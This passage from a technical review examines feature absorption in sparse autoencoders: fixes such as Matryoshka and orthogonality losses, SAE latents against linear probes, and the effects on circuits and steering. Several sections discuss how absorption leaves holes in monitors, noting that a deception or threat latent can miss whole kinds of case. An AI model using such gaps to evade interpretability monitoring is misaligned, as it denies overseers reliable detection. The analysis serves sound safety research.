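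*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) changes the encoder to use matching pursuit. An ordinary encoder computes all latents at once. Matching pursuit picks the latent whose column best matches the activation, subtracts what that latent explains, and picks the next one from the remainder. Given clean columns *x* and *y* and the input *x* + *y*, it selects the latent for one feature, which leaves the other feature, and then selects the latent for that. The parent's latent can be computed without predicting what the child's latent will add to the reconstruction.

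The absorbed dictionary still suits an encoder that chooses latents in turn. If the columns are *x* and (x + y)/√2, the second matches the input x + y exactly and leaves no remainder, so the parent's latent is never selected for that input. When the parent is alone, *x* is the better match and its latent fires. The absorbed dictionary reconstructs every input in one step, while the clean one needs two for inputs with both features. In this small model, choosing latents in turn removes the need for a mismatched encoder row but still rewards absorption. Any protection against absorption would have to come from richer data or from the course of training.

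### Latents with more than one dimension

A concept that forms a ring, as the months do in Mistral-7B, needs at least two dimensions. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that if an ordinary SAE may use fewer latents at once than a feature has dimensions, the number of latents it needs grows without limit as the permitted error shrinks. For a two-dimensional feature and one active latent, halving the error takes at least about twice as many latents. An SAE should therefore be expected to learn one latent per month, with no reliable "month" latent.

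Their alternative, SASA, replaces single latents with groups that each have several decoder directions, and it limits the number of active *groups*. A further penalty keeps a group from using more dimensions than it needs. Absorption within a group no longer helps meet the limit on active groups, because a token can use both a "month" direction and an "October" direction while activating only one group.

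Dalili and Mahdavi compared the units that respond to month names in Mistral-7B. Of the 77 latents selected from an existing SAE, twelve supplied 28% of the set's total activity, whereas two of the eight selected SASA groups supplied 67% of theirs. Within the main group, the averages for the twelve months formed a complete ring in calendar order. In GPT-2 with matched budgets, SASA had less absorption than ordinary SAEs for families of concepts such as months and colours, but its reconstruction was somewhat worse.

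This approach suits compact families of concepts better than it suits the spelling example. A group of a few dimensions can hold twelve months on a ring, but not the separate content of thousands of words that start with S. The approach also changes what a person has to interpret. A group that fires on every month doesn't miss October, but a person has to look at the activations within the group to tell which month is present.

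### Keeping the latents that matter to the output

Martin-Linares and Ling start from the premise that the reconstruction term of an SAE's loss is directly tied to the model's behaviour, while the sparsity term, which rewards absorption, is not. They combine Matryoshka training with distillation, in which a new SAE builds on what an earlier one learned. They guide the distillation with attribution, which estimates how much each latent contributes to the model's output.

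A latent with a hole may matter a great deal, and so may the latent that absorbs its cases, as the ablations at "short" showed. Attribution is used to select latents that matter, so it would keep both. Any reduction in absorption should therefore come mainly from the Matryoshka loss.

### Does a better score mean fewer holes?

An SAE can lower its absorption score without restoring the missed cases, for example by having no specific latents that could absorb the general one. Jin and colleagues tested a version of C2R that penalized all pairs of latents, not just nearest neighbours. Its absorption score was 0.026, less than half that of the full method, but the SAE was worse. The average cosine between nearest columns rose from 0.10 to 0.57, and reconstruction deteriorated.

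Hedging can also lower the absorption score. If a parent's latent points partly in its children's directions, it fires more strongly when they are present, so it is less likely to count as having missed them. The SAEBench score does not penalize main latents that supply too much of the letter's direction. This matters most for Matryoshka SAEs, whose inner levels hedge. In Chanin and colleagues' experiments, the standard Matryoshka loss did well on absorption, but a smaller weight on the inner levels did better on several other tests, which is consistent with this concern.

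First letters may also be an unusually favourable case for the nested loss. There are only 26, they are common, and a latent for one applies to thousands of words, so these latents should easily fit in the first group, ahead of the latents for single words. A rarer parent, such as a concept from one branch of law, might share a later group with its own children and have no protection against absorption by them. First-letter scores can't be used to check whether this happens.

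Some evidence goes beyond spelling. On spurious correlation removal, where higher is better, Jin and colleagues measured 0.035 for BatchTopK, 0.086 for OrtSAE, 0.105 for C2R and 0.117 for the Matryoshka SAE, so the methods with lower absorption scores did better. The test is relevant to holes because if the latent for "female" doesn't fire on some female words, ablating it leaves the signal in place there. But cleaner separation between concepts would also raise the score, so this evidence is indirect.

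The scores therefore justify the claim that these methods, especially Matryoshka training, greatly reduce absorption of first letters, and they make it likely that the methods also reduce absorption of other common, general concepts. To support a stronger claim, researchers would need to measure recall on many hierarchies not used to develop the method, and check that the specific latents still exist and that the general ones fire at the right strength.

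| Method | What it blocks | Absorption score | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka SAE | A silent parent's latent raises the error of the inner levels | Bussmann and colleagues: 0.49 to 0.05; Jin and colleagues: 0.191 to 0.036 | Training about 50% longer, slightly worse reconstruction, more hedging |
| Balance Matryoshka SAE | The same, with weights chosen to offset hedging | Chanin and colleagues: still good at a multiplier of 0.75 | Weights need tuning, and no single one suits every feature |
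| Tied weights | The parent's row can't subtract the child while its column stays clean | Not among the methods compared | Less correction for interference; no protection from crowding out in TopK |
| OrtSAE | The child's column can't contain much of the parent's | Korznikov and colleagues: 0.220 to 0.095; Jin and colleagues: 0.191 to 0.082 | May separate features that really overlap; more dead latents |
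| C2R | The same, with more weight on strongly active latents | Jin and colleagues: 0.191 to 0.066 | Strength needs tuning; may suppress related features |
| Explicit hierarchy | A child's latent can't contribute without its parent's | Not among the methods compared | The SAE must link the right latents |
| Sequential encoder | No need for a mismatched encoder row, but the reward for absorption remains | Not among the methods compared | Latents computed one after another |
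| Subspace latents | Using two directions in a group costs no more than using one | Dalili and Mahdavi: lower for concept families in GPT-2 | Worse reconstruction; groups need further interpretation |
| Attribution-guided distillation | Nothing further by itself; relies on the Matryoshka loss | Not among the methods compared | Extra training; may keep absorbing latents |

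## What holes mean for relying on latents

Calling an SAE faithful can mean that it reconstructs activations accurately, that its latents fire whenever their concepts are present, or that each latent carries its concept's effect on the model's output. Even when the reconstruction is perfect, absorption can make a latent unfaithful in the other two senses.

### Three senses of "faithful"

The two-feature model makes the difference concrete. As before, the parent *x* is present on 25% of inputs and the child *y* on 5%, always with the parent, and absorption is full. Suppose that a later layer reads only the parent's direction. The parent's true effect on the output is then 1 wherever it occurs, and the child's true effect is zero. Ablating each latent in turn gives these results, which are calculations for this example:

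| Input | Parent's true effect | Effect of ablating the parent's latent | Effect of ablating the child's latent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Parent alone | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Parent and child | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The reconstruction is exact on both inputs. The parent's latent fires on four-fifths of the parent's cases, and ablating it has an average effect of 0.8 instead of 1. The child's latent fires on exactly the right inputs, but because of the hole in the parent's latent, a researcher who ablates the child's latent would wrongly conclude that the child influences the output.

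A latent can fire on the right inputs without carrying its concept's full effect. In the partial absorption described earlier, the parent's latent fired at 0.22 when the child was present. If any nonzero activation counts as detection, the latent detects every case, but it carries only 22% of the effect when the child is present. A latent can also fire on all the right tokens while the rest of the model makes no use of its output.

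So a low reconstruction error doesn't show that any particular latent is reliable, and neither does a good detection score if the latent will be used to explain or edit the model.

### Why silence is weak evidence

If 1,000 of a million messages contain a threat, a "threat" latent with perfect precision and 80% recall fires on 800 of them and misses the other 200. About one in 5,000 of the 999,200 messages on which it doesn't fire contains a threat, but that rate is low mainly because threats are rare. If the latent never fired, the rate would still be only one in 1,000.

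What silence contributes is a factor:

odds after silence = odds before × (1 − recall) / (1 − false-alarm rate)

Here the factor is 0.2. If a message has a 50% chance of containing a threat before the latent is checked, that chance falls to about 17% when the latent doesn't fire. With a recall of 99%, it would fall to about 1%. Firing is much stronger evidence in this example, because the latent never fires on a message without a threat.

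Absorption is a bigger problem than average recall suggests, because the latent repeatedly misses the same kind of case. Suppose a conversation contains five threats. If the latent had a 20% chance of missing each one, independently of the others, it would miss all five in only 0.03% of such conversations. But if it never fires on one kind of threat, and a fifth of the conversations contain only that kind, it misses all five in 20% of them, and checking more messages in those conversations doesn't help.

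Recall also depends on the mix of cases. If the kind of threat a latent misses makes up 5% of the threats in a test set, its recall is 95%. If that kind makes up 40% of the threats in use, the same latent's recall falls to 60%. Chanin and colleagues therefore warn against relying on latents as classifiers when the stakes are high, and give bias and deceptive behaviour as examples of what one would want to track completely.

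### Latents against ordinary probes

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a large test of SAE latents as detectors. They assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. For each task, they took Gemma-2-9B's activation at the last token of the text and trained two kinds of classifier.

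The SAE classifiers used the *k* latents whose average firing strength differed most between positive and negative training examples, with *k* set to 16 or 128. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope and had about 16,000, 131,000 and one million latents. The ordinary classifiers used the activation itself and ranged from logistic regression to a small neural network.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding SAE classifiers to a set of other classification methods raised test scores. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and then scored it on test data, because trying many SAEs and reporting the best test score would favour SAEs unfairly. With up to 1,024 training examples, they picked an SAE classifier on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE classifiers lowered the average test score slightly.

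They had expected SAEs to help when data are poor, since a classifier restricted to a few meaningful latents is less able to fit noise. But they saw no meaningful improvement when they cut the training set to as few as two examples or varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. SAE classifiers also had no advantage over logistic regression when up to half the training labels were wrong.

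On eight tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues trained on one kind of text and tested on another, for example in a different language. Logistic regression generally coped better with the change. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent described as "mentions of living rooms" did this almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99. AUC is the chance that a random positive example gets a higher value than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. When they translated the texts into French, the AUC fell to 0.64. They then tried the phrase in 15 other languages. The latent fired most strongly on the English phrase and not at all on the French one.

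A latent that never fired on negative examples and fired on 28% of positive ones would have an AUC of 0.64, because the other 72% would tie with the negatives and ties count as half. Anyone relying on the description and the English score would have expected a far better detector.

The choice of baseline also mattered. In a further comparison on 60 of the tasks, the SAE classifiers' win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6% when they used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. But the rival classifiers still used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues gave them a learned way to combine tokens, the SAE win rate dropped to 8.7%.

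*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026), which defends SAEs for a different purpose, summarises a second large evaluation with a similar result. Wu and colleagues generated texts with and without each of 500 concepts and tried to detect the concept with Gemma-2-2B. Four simple methods beat the SAE, including logistic regression on the activations and asking a language model directly.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result for detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, a task closer to safety. When the test prompts differed in kind from the training prompts, SAEs did worse than linear probes, which also took little compute. Partly for this reason, the team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

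Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) give a more favourable picture of classifiers that use many latents at once. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, they used latents from four layers of Gemma-2-2B to tell AI-generated text from human writing. They trained a logistic regression on each latent's highest value per document, using about 610,000 documents. A second version kept only the latents whose written descriptions predicted their activity well. For comparison, they trained a copy of Gemma-2-2B for the same task.

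The table shows the share of AI texts that each detector catches when it may wrongly flag 5% of human texts:

| Test data | Trained Gemma | All latents | Only well-described latents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Same kind as in training | 98.9% | 84.0% | 75.5% |
| New texts, development set | 77.9% | 90.4% | 80.5% |
| New texts, final test set | 53.2% | 81.8% | 61.3% |
| RAID, a separate benchmark | 74.9% | 86.4% | 78.6% |

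The latents lose by a wide margin on familiar data but win on the new data, even after the filter. The filter lowers the score on the final test set by 20 percentage points, so much of the information the classifier uses is in latents that people can't easily describe. When Dugan and colleagues trained the SAEs further on texts from the task beforehand, the filter made almost no difference on that test set, with scores of 89.1% before and 89.2% after.

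This doesn't overturn the earlier comparisons. The latents were compared with a fully trained model, a classifier based on style features and four published detectors, but not with an ordinary linear probe on the same activations. A model trained on one collection of texts can easily learn that collection's quirks, and a simple probe might have avoided them too.

The filter also offers little protection against holes. Dugan and colleagues score a description by asking a language model to predict from it how active the latent is in 50 documents, some of which don't activate it. If a concept occurs in 1% of documents and its latent misses a fifth of them, only about one in 500 of the documents that don't activate the latent contains the concept. If ten of the 50 documents don't activate the latent, there is about a 2% chance that at least one of them contains the concept.

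### How much of the gap comes from absorption

None of these comparisons shows that absorption caused a loss in performance. That would require showing, for a missed case, that the activation contains the concept and that a more specific latent supplies it, as Chanin and colleagues did for "short". Absorption could explain a lower score for SAE classifiers, but so could missing latents, hedged latents or information that the SAE didn't reconstruct.

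Some of the results in Kantamneni and colleagues are even evidence against absorption as the main cause. Absorption gets worse with SAE width in first-letter tests, but width made little difference in their tasks. SAEs with a higher L0 did better, which could be due to less absorption or simply to more information in the latents. Across eight SAE designs from the two years up to the Matryoshka SAE, newer designs scored slightly higher, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. If absorption were doing these classifiers much harm, the Matryoshka SAE should have stood out, because it nearly eliminates absorption on first letters.

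However, that comparison isn't a sensitive test because it used 16 latents per task, so a classifier could make up for a hole in a general latent by including some of the specific ones. A classifier with a single latent can't do this, so absorption should hurt it most.

The scores also conflict with the usual way of judging SAEs. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post on the same project, the researchers note that newer designs reconstruct activations better at a given sparsity, but they doubt that reconstruction error is a good measure of how useful an SAE is for other tasks.

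The "living room" latent may stand for the English phrase, and its description may have been too broad. This explanation is simpler than absorption, in which a French latent would supply the concept in its place. Nobody has shown that such a French latent exists or that it carries a direction common to both languages.

DeepMind's decision also had several causes. In a public exchange about it, a team member listed absorption, missing features, composite latents and low sensitivity as known faults of SAEs, and mentioned failed attempts at other tasks. They took the gap between the SAEs and linear probes as a sign that the SAEs hadn't found the right concept, or that "harmful intent" isn't a single concept in the model.

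Marks, who had used SAE latents to trace and edit model behaviour, objected to the inference. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not yield classifiers that generalise better than ordinary probes. The experiments test whether a classifier improves when it depends on only a few human-understandable concepts, and it might not, however good the SAE is. He thought a fairer test would let people choose which latents a classifier may use, since this draws on their understanding of the labels.

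His objection is a good reason not to treat a lost comparison as proof that the latents are bad. It matters less to someone who wants to use an existing latent as a detector, because a method that needs fewer resources and catches more cases is better for that purpose, regardless of why it catches more.

### Circuits that change from word to word

A circuit is an account of how parts of a model work together to produce a behaviour. Many researchers describe circuits with SAE latents, because a short list of labelled latents is easier to understand than thousands of unlabelled numbers. Chanin and colleagues warn that absorption may make this list much longer than expected.

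Absorption can make a circuit built from latents misleading even when every link in it is causally correct. If the "short" ablations are typical, a model's answer that a word starts with S depends on the same S direction for both "snake" and "short". The circuit for "snake" would contain the S latent, and a reader would conclude that the model detects the letter and passes it on. The circuit for "short" would contain the latent for that word and no S latent, so a reader would wrongly conclude that the model has memorised the spelling of "short" separately.

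Averaging over many prompts doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the S latent accounts for 85% of the effect on the answer, and 150 word latents account for 0.1% each. A circuit limited to latents that account for at least 1% of the effect would contain only the S latent. It would look simple, but it would miss 15% of the effect and fail completely on the 150 words. Covering 95% of the effect would take another 100 latents, which all do the same thing.

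Circuit analysis can also require specific latents. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how a Claude model wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second, they found active latents for words that rhyme with "it" and for "rabbit", the word that would end the line. They concluded that the model had planned the rhyme, and confirmed this with interventions. Peng and colleagues observe in their position paper that a latent for animals in general couldn't have distinguished planning from improvisation so clearly.

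Absorption is unlikely to undermine that finding, because the specific latent still fires on the right inputs. It is more likely to undermine a claim that a model uses *no* general concept. Lindsey and colleagues also traced the sum 36 + 59 and found latents for a units digit of 5 and for problems of roughly 40 plus 50, which together give 95. If a units-digit latent had a hole at certain sums, the circuits for those sums would contain different latents, and a researcher might wrongly infer that the model uses a separate method to add them.

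One remedy is to group latents that serve the same function and treat them as a single part of the circuit. In the exchange with Marks, another participant praised researchers for accepting, in recent circuit-tracing papers, that people may need to adjust the learned decomposition by hand. He saw this as part of giving up the idea that the method finds the model's true directions.

Grouping latents by label won't repair an absorbed concept, though. The label of the "short" latent doesn't include anything about letters, so only somebody who already suspected that the latent carried the S would put it in the group. It is better to group latents by whether they write a common direction that the later layers use. Finding that direction may require a probe, in which case the circuit depends on a concept that a person specified in advance.

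### Removing a concept and adding one

In the letter-replacement experiment described earlier, Chanin and colleagues swapped one letter's latent for another's. The swap changed some tokens completely and others not at all. In a breakdown for two SAEs, with 100 tokens for each original letter, success also varied with both the original letter and the new one.

If absorption causes the failures, the edited activation should still contain the old letter along with the new one. On an ordinary S-word, the edit removes the S component and adds, say, a D component of normal size. If another latent has absorbed the S, the S latent is already off, so switching it off changes nothing. The edit still adds the D component, which ends up about as strong as the S component that remains. With partial absorption, the edit removes only part of the S component. If the S latent supplies 22% of it, the other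 78% stays in the activation alongside the new letter.

One could test this by splitting the tokens based on whether the old letter's latent fired before the edit. Failures should be concentrated among the tokens where it didn't fire, and removing the S direction from the other latents as well should turn many of those failures into successes. The published averages don't split the tokens this way.

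Other explanations are possible. Chanin and colleagues keep the SAE's reconstruction error in the activation, so any information about the letter in that error survives the edit. A later layer might also compute the letter from the word itself. An average strength for the new letter may be too low for some tokens.

Edits succeeded more often with about 16,000 latents than with 65,000, and with an L0 of 75 to 150. Chanin and colleagues link this to the better F1 scores of such latents. But in the early layers, average F1 peaked at an L0 of only about 25 to 50, so F1 scores don't fully explain why a higher L0 worked better for edits. Less absorption or less mixing of correlated features could also explain it.

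Absorption should interfere less with adding a concept than with removing one. The parent's decoder column still contains only the parent's direction, so strengthening the parent's latent adds the right direction even though the latent has holes. The main risk is adding too much of the concept where another latent already supplies it. Strengthening a child's latent also adds the parent concept.

In steering experiments that Peng and colleagues summarise, Wu and colleagues tried to make a model mention a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, by strengthening the latent that best predicted it. Asking for the concept in the prompt and fine-tuning the model both worked better. Absorption is a poor explanation for this result. A hole in the encoder doesn't by itself damage the direction that the latent writes, although Peng and colleagues say that unreliable firing directly harms steering.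 Models also learn to follow instructions, which gives prompting an advantage over any edit of the activations.

Removing a concept is different, particularly when nobody has labelled examples of it. Marks thinks most of the value of interpretability lies in such cases. His example is a classifier that predicts people's professions partly from their gender. A person reads the labels of the latents that the classifier uses and ablates the ones related to gender, without needing any data labelled by gender.

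If an occupation latent has absorbed part of the gender direction, someone choosing which latents to ablate by reading their labels has no reason to pick it, and some of the gender signal remains. The usual check would be to measure the latents' recall on labelled examples, but those are missing here. Marks also acknowledges that deleting gendered words from the text worked well on this task, so success there is weaker support for SAEs than it first appeared.

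### Discovery needs less recall

Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that the disappointing results all come from tasks in which a person names a concept in advance and uses the SAE to detect it or steer with it. They say SAEs do better when the person wants to discover unknown concepts.

They describe a method by Movva and colleagues for finding out what makes news headlines attract readers. It trains an SAE on vectors that represent whole headlines, selects the latents that best predict engagement, and has a language model describe them. Each description becomes a hypothesis, for example that headlines expressing surprise get more clicks. A language model then reads the headlines and labels which ones contain the concept, and the researchers test the hypothesis on those labels. This test doesn't use the latent, so a hole in the latent no longer affects the result.

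An invented example shows how much recall matters before that point. Suppose 250 of 1,000 headlines mention an animal, which adds ten clicks on average:

| Recall of the "animal" latent | Headlines on which it fires | Apparent effect | Headlines needed for equally strong evidence |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 250 | 10.0 clicks | 1,000 |
| 80% | 200 | 9.4 clicks | about 1,300 |
| 20% | 50 | 7.9 clicks | about 6,300 |

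The calculation assumes that the latent has perfect precision, that click counts are equally variable, and that the headlines it misses resemble the ones it catches. A latent that misses a fifth of its cases would be a poor safety monitor, but researchers can use it to find the hypothesis almost as easily as they could with a perfect one. Even at a recall of 20%, the effect would be clear in a large enough collection of headlines.

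Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that fires on ungrammatical sentences, but its AUC was only 0.76 on a standard collection of sentences labelled for grammar. When they read the sentences on which the latent and the labels differed, they found that many of the labels were wrong. The majority vote of three language models differed from the label on 25% of 1,000 sentences. Despite being a mediocre detector, the latent helped reveal the labelling errors, though logistic regression on the activations could identify the same problem.

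Severe absorption can still prevent a search from finding a concept. Suppose an SAE has a latent for each of 50 animals, with five headlines each, but no working latent for animals in general. The evidence for any one animal, measured as the effect divided by its uncertainty, is then about an eighth as strong as it would be for a general animal latent. The search also has to compare 50 candidates, so it may well find nothing. Even a search that finds one relevant concept may have missed others, so an audit that finds no deception latent can't establish that a model doesn't deceive.

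The final check isn't always available either. A language model can label headlines for surprise because surprise is visible in the text, but the text may not reveal whether a model is concealing what it represents. When it doesn't, labels can't replace the latent, and researchers have to use interventions instead, as Lindsey and colleagues did with the rhyme.

How much this defence helps depends on which uses of SAEs matter most. The DeepMind team member quoted earlier agreed that the best applications of SAEs are in discovery, but wasn't sure these should be the field's central focus. Marks estimated that only about 35% of interpretability's expected value comes from finding problems nobody anticipated.

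### Can a group of latents fill the hole?

In the two-feature model, the parent is present exactly when either its own latent or the child's latent fires. A monitor that checks both latents therefore still detects the parent perfectly despite absorption, and the child's latent gives a more specific warning.

Choosing the group is difficult. Kantamneni and colleagues rank latents by how much their average strength differs between positive and negative examples. Suppose the main latent fires at strength 1 on 70% of the positive examples, for a difference of 0.7. A word latent that fires at strength 5 on 1% of them has a difference of only 0.05. An unrelated latent that fires at strength 2 on 40% of the positives and 35% of the negatives has a difference of 0.1, so it ranks higher than the word latent. This ranking therefore tends to leave out the rare latents that would fill the holes. A group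 of 128 has more room for them than a group of 16, and larger groups did perform better in the study.

More latents can also bring in irrelevant ones. When Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank eight latents by relevance and kept only the best, the AUC on altered text rose by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for a task about whether a sentence answers a question. Both gains were small compared with the loss caused by the change of text. On a third task, identifying politicians, they concluded that all eight latents were necessary. (The text says that pruning *raised* the AUC by 0.077 there, which can't support that conclusion, so the sign is probably a mistake.)

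Someone with enough labelled examples can assemble a good group of latents, but the same examples could also train an ordinary probe, which usually did at least as well in these comparisons. The group's remaining advantage is that its latents have names. Absorption weakens this advantage, because the name of an absorbing latent leaves out the concept the classifier uses it for. A detector like Dugan and colleagues', which explains each decision by listing the latents that contributed most, might attribute the same general clue to different specific concepts in different documents.

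The toy model suggests a way to avoid choosing a group. The parent's decoder column is clean even when its encoder row has a hole, so one can take the dot product of the reconstruction with that column instead of checking whether the latent fired. When both features are present, the result is (x + y)·x = 1, which is correct. On "short", where the word latent supplies about the usual amount of S, the dot product should also be close to normal.

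Reading activations along the latent's decoder column would recover absorbed cases without new labels, but it would be less precise, because it can't discount interference from overlapping features as the encoder row can. Any hedging in the column would also carry over to the reading. Whether the gain in recall outweighs the extra false alarms has to be tested on real activations.

### The case for a narrower label

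Another defence is that the latent is accurate and only its label is wrong. In the two-feature model, the parent's latent fires exactly when the parent is present without the child, so with that as its label, its precision and recall are both 100%. By analogy, latent 6510 might mean "starts with S, unless a word latent covers it", in which case it is correct not to fire on "short".

Some latents should have a narrower label. "The English phrase 'living room'" describes that latent better than "mentions of living rooms", and a person can find the better label by trying a few translations. The same goes for the separate latents for "l" and "L".

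The label for latent 6510 is less useful because it leaves out which words are exceptions. A list of them might have dozens of entries with nothing in common except that this particular SAE handles them differently. Knowing which words have their own latents isn't enough to predict the exceptions, because under partial absorption the S latent still fires on some of those words. Under a fixed budget, whether it fires also depends on how strongly other latents respond.

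Chanin and colleagues account for this problem in their definition of "interpretable". They count a latent as interpretable if it behaves as a reasonable inspection of its activations suggests. By that standard, an accurate label doesn't make a latent interpretable if nobody could have found that label by inspecting the latent.

The label also describes the SAE as much as the language model. Another SAE with a different width, trained on the same activations, may have different exceptions even though the model's representation of S hasn't changed. However, in the work on atomic features, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs for text-embedding models on five different collections of text and found that any two SAEs shared 26% to 59% of their features. Principal component analysis, an older way of finding directions in data, mostly gave 0% and never more than 15%. Many latents therefore probably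 reflect something in the model. But matching latents needn't agree on every input, so their exceptions may still differ.

Finally, the narrower label corrects only the description of when the latent fires. The S latent's decoder column still points along the general S direction, so strengthening the latent adds "starts with S" with no exceptions. The "short" latent also needs a new label, since it now represents both the word and its first letter. For someone using a latent to monitor for deception, the corrected label amounts to "deception, except where another latent represents it", and they would still need to know which latents those are.
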